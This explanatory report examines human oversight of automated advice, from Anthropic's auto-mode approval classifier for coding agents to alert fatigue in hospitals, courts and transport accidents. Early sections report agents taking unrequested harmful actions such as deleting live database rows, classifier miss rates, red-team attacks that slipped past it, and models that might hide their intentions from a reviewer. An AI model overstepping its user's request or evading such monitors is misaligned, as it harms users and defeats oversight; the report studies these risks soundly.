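Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, where the classifier approves actions, 2.4% of sessions did.

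This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode but checks each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and they will look worse even if both kinds of approval are equally effective.

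The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety software flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both modes.

### Replacing approval with an automatic check

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since programmers can review the edits later. The classifier checks riskier actions, including most shell commands, against what the user asked for. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

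OpenAI had released a similar system in April. In its snapshot, the automatic reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, which left people with three decisions instead of the 720 they would have made under manual approval.

The best argument for this change is that few users were reviewing carefully anyway. A quarter of Claude Code sessions started with approval requests switched off, so even an imperfect check is an improvement. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest standing permissions, so the classifier now checks commands that nobody was reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same problem at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python".

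Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with its classifier is "arguably a regression". An earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of those cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch such mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

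Outside evidence is limited. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so neither figure estimates how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that its own reviewer does not guarantee security, and warns against relying on it to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

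### Whether fewer decisions make people better overseers

The main objection is that people who make fewer decisions get less practice at oversight. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A programmer who is asked about three actions in 10,000 may not have followed the earlier ones, and so may struggle to judge the three they are asked about.

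However, each of those three requests is much more likely to be a real problem than a typical request among the original 720, because the automatic reviewer has already flagged all three.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some idea of whether people become stricter when they get fewer requests. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

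| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved 8 actions and the participant decided the other 10 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules the participant set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who did not block more of them despite having fewer requests to answer. They spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds compared with 8, perhaps because the model had already removed the easy ones. Participants who set rules mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about.

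People in all three groups blocked a far larger share of the actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's requests described everyday consequences in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes. The actions were also less clearly wrong. When participants decided every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many probably thought was helpful.

The results suggest that an automatic check improves safety mainly by blocking actions itself, rather than by making people more attentive to the remaining requests. But the objection about lost practice assumes that approving requests was useful practice. Someone who approves 95% of dangerous commands after 50 requests is getting little useful practice, so removing those requests may do little harm if the person then reviews plans and finished code more carefully. Many developers would prefer to work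 that way. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### How developers check agents' work

Developers put effort into plans, but they may rely on them too much. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

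Many participants took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's output. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. But one participant working on a larger system said he read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

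An agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the code, so careful code review doesn't make up for careless approval of the agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers about both practices. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers were most likely to approve access to the internet and outside services without close review (36%) and least likely to do so for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

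Of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These are associations in self-reported data, and developers who know the risks may be more willing to admit that they skip close review. Only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have little record to check later.

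People can be confident in work they have not checked well enough, as a laboratory study shows. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

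Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who seldom did. This suggests that overseeing an agent depends more on being able to do the work than on having approved a lot of it, which is relevant to the objection about lost practice.

Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their earlier solutions performed. Seeing the agent fail also seemed to help, but only briefly. When a task with an obvious failure came immediately before one with a hidden fault, participants fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task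 difficulty.

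## What workers say about ignoring AI advice

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but refusal rates don't show why. To find out, researchers have to ask people or watch them work, as they have done with journalists, judges, radiologists, social workers and junior doctors. Although these studies are small and mostly involve tools older than today's language models, they reveal reasons for ignoring advice, and for keeping quiet about it, that don't appear in logs.

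### Courts and newsrooms

The sociologist Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, then studied three criminal courts in the United States and one in France. Newsroom managers had installed software such as Chartbeat on every employee's computer to track how many people read each article and for how long. Many courts had adopted risk scores like those in Kentucky and Virginia.

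*Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that managers in both fields liked to call their organisations data-driven, but staff in some newsrooms didn't use the software, and some avoided it on principle. One writer found the statistics stressful. Many judges and prosecutors didn't use the algorithms' scores, and many court staff doubted the reliability of tools built by private companies.

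Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) calls this gap between intended and actual effects "decoupling". It describes staff who limited an algorithm's influence by foot-dragging, gaming it or criticising it openly. Open criticism alerts managers to a problem, but foot-dragging can pass for slowness, and someone who games a tool appears to be using it.

Christin and Sarah Brayne compared courts with the police and found that people in both resented predictive algorithms because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. Some responded by obscuring the data, which would make any log built on it less reliable. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats this sense of threat as a source of algorithm aversion, so people may reject a tool they have never seen make a mistake.

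Brayne and Christin argue that algorithms move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than removing it. The Virginia plea deals that prosecutors settled before anyone had calculated a risk score may be an example.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. Judges can also cite a score without being guided by it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large American criminal courts, found that judges selectively cited scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. An auditor who searched the transcripts for mentions of the score would count those hearings as use, even if the judge had decided first and then looked for support.

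### Three radiology departments with similar tools

The most detailed observations come from *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), which studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital over ten months and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments had AI tools, one to detect lung cancer, one to detect breast cancer and one to estimate the maturity of a child's bones. All three tools used neural networks, had strong published results and gave no reasons for their output.

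Radiologists in three departments made their own judgement first and then looked at the AI's, so a record of who opened the results would have shown every department using its tool. In each department, the AI disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers observed, but only the lung radiologists regularly incorporated its results into their final judgements.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
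|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in thin slices | Mammogram | One X-ray of the hand |
| Uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Low |
| Usual response when the AI disagreed | Examined the marked area closely and often revised the diagnosis | Looked briefly and dismissed the result | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed the estimate |

The AI marked three spots that one lung radiologist had not flagged. He examined each, accepted two and rejected the third. Another phoned a technician when the AI's results failed to load, and reluctantly wrote her report without them. Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They often already knew the marked area from earlier images, and one called checking the AI's results "just another step for me to do".

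Radiologists in all three departments were frustrated that they couldn't find out why the AI gave a particular result, so this opacity can't by itself explain the difference between the departments. The lung radiologists got around it by checking the AI's claim instead of its reasoning. They could scroll through the tissue around a marked spot, change the contrast and compare earlier scans until they were satisfied that the spot was or wasn't a nodule. Radiologists given a bone age of "11 years 8 months" had no spot to examine, and their textbook had standard images only for whole years.

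Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to investigate an AI's results when the tool reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have rich evidence to check the results against. The lung department had an advantage on several of these, so comparing the three departments can't show which mattered most. Developers could have added a map of the X-ray areas that most influenced the bone-age estimate, but the hospital's version didn't have one. It might have made checking easier, though radiologists would still have needed time to use it.

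Some of the neglect was deliberate. One breast radiologist explained that if an area worried you, you couldn't skip the biopsy just because the AI had marked it as normal. The AI's output for those areas had no effect on the decision. That counts as disengagement, but a cautious doctor could defend it because missing a cancer is usually worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. The researchers' observations explain how radiologists come to underuse an AI, as they did in the chest X-ray experiment, but without long-term patient outcomes the researchers couldn't tell whether ignoring the AI helped or harmed patients.

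### Hotline workers who agree against their judgement

Staff at the Allegheny County child-protection hotline, who had resisted many of the wrong scores caused by a software fault, have also described their reasons. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work.

Workers often disagreed with a score because they had information that it didn't reflect. Repeated reports raise a family's score, but a screener who has spoken to the callers may realise that two parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other. In another case, workers attributed a high score to the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Many also thought that the score was the wrong measure because it predicts whether a child will be removed from home within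 two years, whereas they were trying to decide whether the child was safe now.

The county deliberately told workers little about the model, to discourage them from manipulating it. They learned how the score worked by betting on what it would be, or by calculating it with and without a particular relative. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 when she reran it with no apparent change to the inputs.

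Despite these doubts, workers sometimes followed scores they thought were wrong. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew whether there was an acceptable rate, but some felt they had overridden too many in certain months. One worker said they did not want "to be accused of not using the tool". Overriding a mandatory screen-in also meant writing an explanation, which workers found tedious.

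Workers' explanations were also meant to serve as feedback on the score. Some workers never heard back, others were told why the score was right, and some gave up. Those who gave up told the researchers that they now discussed the tool's behaviour less with colleagues and thought they disagreed with it less often. If agreement rose because staff had stopped objecting, a manager could easily mistake it for growing trust.

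### Doctors who feel no fatigue

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. It treats alert fatigue as a state of mind rather than a declining response rate. The doctors described three forms of it: failing to notice alerts, using mental shortcuts to dismiss them, and struggling with alerts that took too much effort to interpret.

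The doctors consistently described the third form as tiring, but often didn't feel fatigued when they used shortcuts. They recognised an alert by its title, colour or layout and closed it, which felt efficient. One called the process "so mindless". Another said the alerts in their hospital's record system weren't effective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

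That remark is a problem for any survey that uses reported fatigue to measure disengagement. Suppose two wards have 100 doctors each, and 10% of doctors who have stopped reading alerts report fatigue, compared with 60% of those who still read them.

| | Doctors who have stopped reading | Doctors who still read | Doctors who report fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 80 | 20 | 8 + 12 = 20 |
| Ward B | 20 | 80 | 2 + 48 = 50 |

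A hospital that relied on the survey would send help to ward B, although ward A has four times as many doctors who don't read their alerts. The hospital could also mistake a redesign that made alerts easier to dismiss for a remedy, because doctors might report less fatigue when they were reading less.

Newton and colleagues recommend adding doctors' own reports to measures such as override rates and response times. Those reports are a sensible way to find out how burdensome alerts are. To find out whether doctors read the alerts, it would be better to ask them in a survey what the last alert said, or when an alert last changed a decision.

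The interviews also suggest how ignoring alerts becomes normal. New doctors asked colleagues how to respond and watched them click through the alerts with visible annoyance. Several felt an unspoken pressure to be efficient. When an alert went to a team, each member could assume that someone else would deal with it. A doctor who has learned the habit this way may not see it as something to report.

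### Motives that a log would show

The motives in these studies would leave different traces in a log, and some might leave none.

| Motive | Example | What a log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | A supervisor doubts a score that changes for no apparent reason | Overrides, if staff feel free to make them |
| Time pressure | A doctor clicks through alerts on a ward round | Shorter dwell times and more dismissals at busy hours |
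| Duplicated work | A breast radiologist has already judged the area that the AI marks | An opened result and an unchanged diagnosis |
| Fear of blame | A hotline worker accepts a score to avoid criticism | Agreement |
| Protection of professional judgement | A judge or police officer resents being second-guessed | Low uptake if the software records who opens it, otherwise often nothing |

Time pressure is the easiest to detect because logs usually record the time of each response. But it can affect people in different ways. The doctors dismissed more alerts when they were busy, while one hotline worker said she usually followed the score more when in a hurry. An analyst who looked only for rising override rates would miss the effect of time pressure on her.

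Fear of blame is the hardest to detect, because workers who feel it agree with the tool, as managers hope they will. But it can also make people more attentive. One junior doctor was grateful for alerts about medicines for patients going home, because a mistake could be disastrous and the doctor would be legally responsible. The hotline workers, by contrast, feared criticism for disagreeing with the tool. An organisation that wants people to check advice should hold them responsible for the decision without penalising them for how often they disagree.

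One junior doctor said having to explain an override made doctors at least skim the alert. Another said nobody had told them how to respond, so they chose whatever seemed to make sense. Staff who fear blame have even less incentive to give their real reason.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

These interview samples are too small to show how common a motive is, though they can show that it exists. If one doctor in 20 has a particular motive, a random sample of 20 doctors has a 36% chance of including nobody who has it (0.95^20 = 0.36). The Australian doctors volunteered after seeing posters, emails and presentations or hearing about the study through the researchers' contacts. They were therefore not a random sample, and people with strong views about alerts may be more likely to come forward. As far as the researchers knew, none of the doctors used AI-based alerts. Newton and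 colleagues suggest that doctors might accept such alerts automatically, rather than reject them, if the alerts were usually right.

People may also be wrong about their own behaviour. One of the hotline screeners in Kawakami and colleagues' study said they had never changed a recommendation because of the score. The researchers then watched the same person switch from screening out a report to screening it in after seeing a high score, explaining "I have to recommend it". The score wasn't high enough to make screening in mandatory. The researchers watched only seven screeners make recommendations with the tool, so they can't say how often this happens. But they caught the contradiction only because they were watching. Newton and colleagues had no observations or usage data to check the doctors' accounts against, so they couldn't have told if a doctor sincerely but mistakenly claimed to read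 every alert.

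## Accidents and software faults that ignored warnings helped to hide

Hospitals learn about most broken alerts from the people who receive them, so a fault can last for years if nobody notices or complains. Investigators have also traced a few disasters partly to warnings that an organisation had switched off or that its staff had stopped acting on. The systems in these cases followed rules written by people and were not modern AI, but they relied on human attention as AI advice does.

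### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, commonly causes an underactive thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year, and its record software reminded doctors when a test was due. In November 2009, the software's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which still checked for code 40.

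*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the fault lasted until February 2013. Adam Wright found it by accident when he tried to demonstrate the reminder and it didn't appear. The hospital fixed it the next day.

The fault was hard to spot because the reminder never stopped completely. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and new patients would not have triggered a reminder in their first year anyway. After that, the number of reminders fell gradually as old patients came off the drug and new ones replaced them. The researchers estimate that the reminder should have appeared 33,293 times during the fault. It appeared 23,519 times, 29% fewer.

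They then plotted the daily count for each of the hospital's 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status, apparently while meaning to edit a different rule, and had left the required values blank, so no child could meet them. The reminder started working again in 2011 after someone removed the conditions. Nobody recorded either change, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

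| Fault | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid reminder missed new patients | 9,774 missing | Over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead reminder stopped | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Researchers plotted past alerts |
| Upgrade triggered false reminders of many kinds | 859,182 extra | A few days | Many users reported it immediately |
| Reminder to prescribe drugs such as aspirin ignored existing prescriptions | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

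The counts overstate the number of patients affected, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times.

Users quickly reported the faults that produced extra alerts. After the upgrade, the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed reminders to order mammograms and check his cholesterol. Doctors at this hospital were therefore still paying some attention to alerts, but it takes far less attention to notice many absurd alerts than to notice that a sensible one is missing.

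Wright and colleagues did not measure whether doctors had been reading the thyroid reminder before it failed, so their study doesn't establish that inattention prolonged the fault. Both a doctor who always closed the reminder unread and a careful doctor who remembered to order the test without it would have had no reason to notice it was gone. The researchers were also surprised that users had often known about malfunctions when software developers and safety managers did not. So a lack of fault reports can mean that users noticed a problem but the people who could fix it never heard about it.

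Other hospitals also depend on users to find malfunctions. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the researchers' survey, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only nine had found any through ongoing tests. The respondents volunteered through a professional mailing list, so these shares may not be typical. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from various healthcare organisations, including some in which an alert failed to appear.

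### Fault reports in the form of insults

Doctors who override an alert can often type a reason. At Partners HealthCare, the group that includes Brigham and Women's, a student researcher noticed that some of these comments expressed strong frustration with the alerts. Partners kept the comments for audits and did not send them to anyone who could repair the software. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested whether the comments could reveal faults.

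Of the 282 alert rules that fired between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments on each of these 120 rules and checked the complaints against patients' records. They called a rule broken if it had fired at least once against its own stated logic. By this standard, 62 of the 120 were broken. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for important information in the patient's chart.

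Some of the rudest comments were accurate. The software filed the beta blocker carvedilol in a different drug class, so one alert recommended a beta blocker for patients with heart disease who were already taking carvedilol. Doctors responded with "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". Another alert warned of low potassium when the laboratory had entered text instead of a number, for example because the blood sample was spoiled. After the hospital fixed this fault, the alert appeared 474 times a week instead of 977, so about half of its earlier warnings had probably been false.

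The researchers also looked for a quick way to decide which rules to investigate first. Ranking them by how often people commented did not help. Eight of the top 20 had a fault or needed improvement, while a random order would be expected to produce about 12. Doctors may also comment on working alerts to explain why a patient is an exception. Ranking rules by the share of comments with irritable words or punctuation worked much better, with 16 of the top 20 faulty or in need of improvement. A trained text classifier found 17 but took much more work to prepare. The hospital group now emails every comment from the previous day to the team that maintains the alerts, with irritable comments highlighted.

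Reflexive dismissal would reduce these reports, because someone who closes an alert unread can't object to its content. Suppose a broken alert appears 200 times a week and 2% of the people who read it write a comment. If everyone reads it, it receives ten comments, the study's minimum, in two and a half weeks. If 95% of people close it unread, that takes 50 weeks. Aaron and colleagues did not test whether dismissal has this effect. Bad alerts might also make the remaining readers angrier and more likely to comment, which would offset some of the loss.

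The 162 rules with fewer than ten comments are therefore hard to interpret. Some may have worked so well that nobody complained, and others may have been faulty but produced alerts that nobody read. The researchers did not investigate these rules, so their total of 75 faulty or improvable rules is a minimum. Comments also can't reveal an alert that fails to appear, like the thyroid reminder, because users have nothing to comment on. A drop in the daily number of alerts can reveal such a fault, but not a rule that has been wrong from the start. The group now monitors both comments and daily alert counts.

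Comments about AI advice might be harder to use than comments about rule-based alerts. If a doctor writes that a patient already takes a beta blocker, anyone can confirm the error from the chart. A doctor may also be right to call a machine-learning model's 30% estimate of sepsis risk absurd, but there is no written rule to compare the estimate with. An engineer would usually need many similar cases to tell a fault from an unlucky prediction.

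### Screening 1,500 alerts by how often people override them

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a Mayo Clinic study, started with overrides instead of comments. It screened about 1,500 different alerts that had interrupted hospital staff in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of those were overridden at a steady rate throughout, and overrides of the other three rose sharply.

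The researchers call these alerts malfunctioning, using the word for any undesired output, not only for broken software. A panel of more than 30 experts reviewed the eight steady ones. Four existed mainly to meet regulatory or documentation requirements, three had design problems, and one overlapped with colleagues' work. An alert about suicidal thoughts, for example, could fire because a patient's history listed depression, even if the patient was in hospital for something else. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time, which is worrying because it teaches them to dismiss a serious warning.

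The team investigated in depth one of the three alerts with rising overrides. It warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, when the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The software had no logical error and had not changed. The alert was designed for infection-control staff but also interrupted bedside nurses, who felt that such monitoring wasn't their job. The researchers recommended sending it silently and only to infection-control staff.

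This method finds alerts that waste attention, and fixing them could make staff more willing to read the rest. It is less suited to finding alerts that have stopped firing. The researchers looked for sudden falls as well as rises, but their threshold was a doubling or halving in frequency. A decline as gradual as the thyroid reminder's could easily fail to reach that threshold over six months.

### Korean Air flight 801 and the alarm that was switched off

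On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam at night flew into a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crash mainly on the captain's poor briefing and flying of the approach and on the other two crew members' failure to check what he was doing. It also listed as contributing factors the captain's fatigue, the airline's training, and a decision by the FAA, which ran Guam's radar control, to restrict an alarm.

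The alarm was part of a ground system that alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low. The aircraft's own ground-proximity warning did sound, but the captain didn't react to it. Guam's ground system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. From February 1995, new software blocked all alerts within 54 nautical miles, leaving a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area. FAA representatives said this was a temporary measure to reduce false warnings, but the agency could not explain the specific reasons for it.

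An FAA inspection in July 1995 recorded the restriction as "informational", so nobody had to correct it. Another inspection in April 1997 didn't mention it. The FAA adjusted the software to reduce false alerts and restored full coverage 17 days after the crash. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

In a simulation, the unrestricted system gave a warning about 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time to save the aircraft, but that assumes the radar controller would have noticed the alarm and called the airport tower, the tower would have warned the crew, and the crew would have responded. The controller was supposed to be monitoring the flight but had stopped. He did not notice a low-altitude warning that appeared on a different display in front of him six seconds before the crash.

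The investigation established that the FAA had disabled a useful alarm and had twice failed to act on that fact, but not that Guam's controllers had been ignoring the alarm before the FAA restricted it. Other accounts give different reasons for the alarm's silence. An online commentary, RVS's *guam korean airlines b747*, blames errors in newly installed software, which contradicts the NTSB's finding that the restriction was deliberate. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* says the agency inhibited the system "due to reliability concerns".

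### Eight thousand track alarms a week

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The Metro located trains by sending an electrical signal through each section of track. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the control system treated a section as occupied when the signal did not arrive. Where the collision happened, faulty equipment was generating a stray signal that resembled the real one, so the control system registered the section as empty and sent the approaching train a command to accelerate to 55 miles an hour.

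The fault had begun about five days earlier, when workers replaced a component, and almost every train since had gone undetected in that section. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), these failures would have set off alarms in the control centre. But the centre's software raised about 3,000 alarms a week for track that wrongly appeared empty and 5,000 for track that wrongly appeared occupied, or one every 76 seconds on average. The Metro classed them as minor, and if nobody responded to one within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it.

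The software also had a rule for "ghost trains", which appeared on the controllers' screens because of faulty signals. If the track stopped reporting a train for 30 seconds, the software removed it from the screen without an alarm. The rule cleared more than 1,000 ghosts a week, but it would also remove a real train that the track had stopped detecting.

The NTSB wrote that so many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. It inferred this from the number of alarms rather than measuring how controllers responded to them. It was also unclear what controllers were supposed to do about an alarm, so even an attentive controller might not have acted. The investigators concluded that controllers could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming. They made a similar finding about the driver of the moving train, who had good reason to trust the automatic controls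 and braked too late to stop.

The official causes were the faulty equipment and the Metro's failure to use a better test across the network. The Metro had developed that test after two near-collisions in 2005, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about it. The official causes did not include alarm fatigue, although the NTSB did criticise managers for giving track faults a low priority. About 100 of the network's 3,000 track sections produced most of the alarms, so repairing those sections might have made the remaining alarms worth investigating.

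### Target's security alerts

In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. The company's security software detected some of their malware and raised alerts before the theft was complete. Target acknowledged in March 2014 that its security team had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. Staff of a US Senate committee, relying largely on public reporting, listed the alerts among several missed chances to stop the attack.

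If Target's account of the breach is right, people examined at least some of the evidence and misjudged it. That is a different failure from closing an alert unread, although commentators often cite the breach as an example of alert fatigue. To tell which failure occurred, investigators would need to know what the team looked at before it decided and how it had treated similar alerts that turned out to be harmless.

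### What cases with bad endings leave out

People study these three cases because they ended badly, and that can make ignored alarms look more dangerous than they are. Suppose 800 of 1,000 control rooms have too many false alarms, and every room has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, regardless of its alarms. An average year would have ten accidents, eight of them in rooms with too many false alarms. Someone who read only the ten accident reports might blame the false alarms, even though they made no difference. To learn whether false alarms matter, a researcher would have to compare accident rates in rooms with many and rooms with few.

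After the Metro collision, investigators knew which track section to look at, but the controllers had seen its alarms among thousands of others. Knowing in hindsight which alerts mattered also makes it easy to judge Target's analysts harshly.

Accident reports can also make hidden faults seem rarer than they are. The track section involved in the Metro's 2005 near-collisions had been failing to detect trains since at least 1988. Guam's alarm had been restricted for two and a half years before the crash. During such quiet periods, managers can easily conclude that a warning is unnecessary. When someone reads an alert and prevents an accident, an investigation seldom follows.

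The hospital studies are less affected by this selection because Wright and colleagues plotted every active alert, whether or not anything had gone wrong. But the studies did not measure whether patients came to harm, so they are better evidence of how long faults can last than of the damage faults cause.

Evidence about AI agents has the same bias as the accident reports. The 290 reports of damaged files, for example, can't show how often people approve an agent's actions without reading them and nothing goes wrong.

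## Signals and tests that reveal disengagement

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are still paying attention before an accident happens. But it can't tell from the override rate, the figure it is most likely to have, because a careful reviewer and a disengaged one can have the same rate, as did the two doctors who each closed 90% of their alerts. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are valid, meaning they point to a real problem.

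| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Invalid alerts accepted, out of 900 | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of valid alerts accepted | 80% | 10% |
| Share of invalid alerts accepted | 2% | 10% |
| Acceptance gap | 78 points | 0 points |

The last row measures how far a reviewer's responses depend on whether the alert is valid:

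acceptance gap = share of valid alerts accepted − share of invalid alerts accepted

The same measure works for people who approve an AI agent's actions. In this case, it is the share of sound actions they approve minus the share of unsound actions they approve. Someone who approves 97% of each has a gap of zero.

An override rate can look alarming even when few of the overrides are mistakes. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where, between 2019 and 2021, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so most of the overrides that pharmacists questioned probably needed correcting. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced about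 half of the alerts.

### Finding out which alerts were valid

To calculate the gap, an auditor has to decide which alerts were valid without being influenced by how the reviewer responded. An alert should count as valid if it pointed to a real danger for the patient when it appeared, given what the reviewer could have known then. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* used a different standard. It found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, as the others were irrelevant or concerned problems that doctors were already dealing with. That standard is sensible for counting patients who still need help. But if an auditor used it to calculate the gap, every alert that a doctor had handled well would count as invalid, and doctors would appear never to act on a valid one.

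The auditor also has to check alerts that people accepted. Hospital studies often examine only overrides. For instance, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) assessed prescribers' reasons for overriding alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. In the example above, 98% of reviewer A's overrides are correct, but so are 90% of reviewer B's. Checking accepted alerts would distinguish the reviewers much faster, because in a sample of ten from each, about eight of A's would be valid and about one of B's.

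Separate totals for validity and response are not enough either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that, of 382 alerts, 28 were relevant and 200 were overridden. Depending on how many of the relevant alerts doctors overrode, their override rate for the other alerts could be anywhere from 51 percentage points lower than for the relevant ones to 56 points higher.

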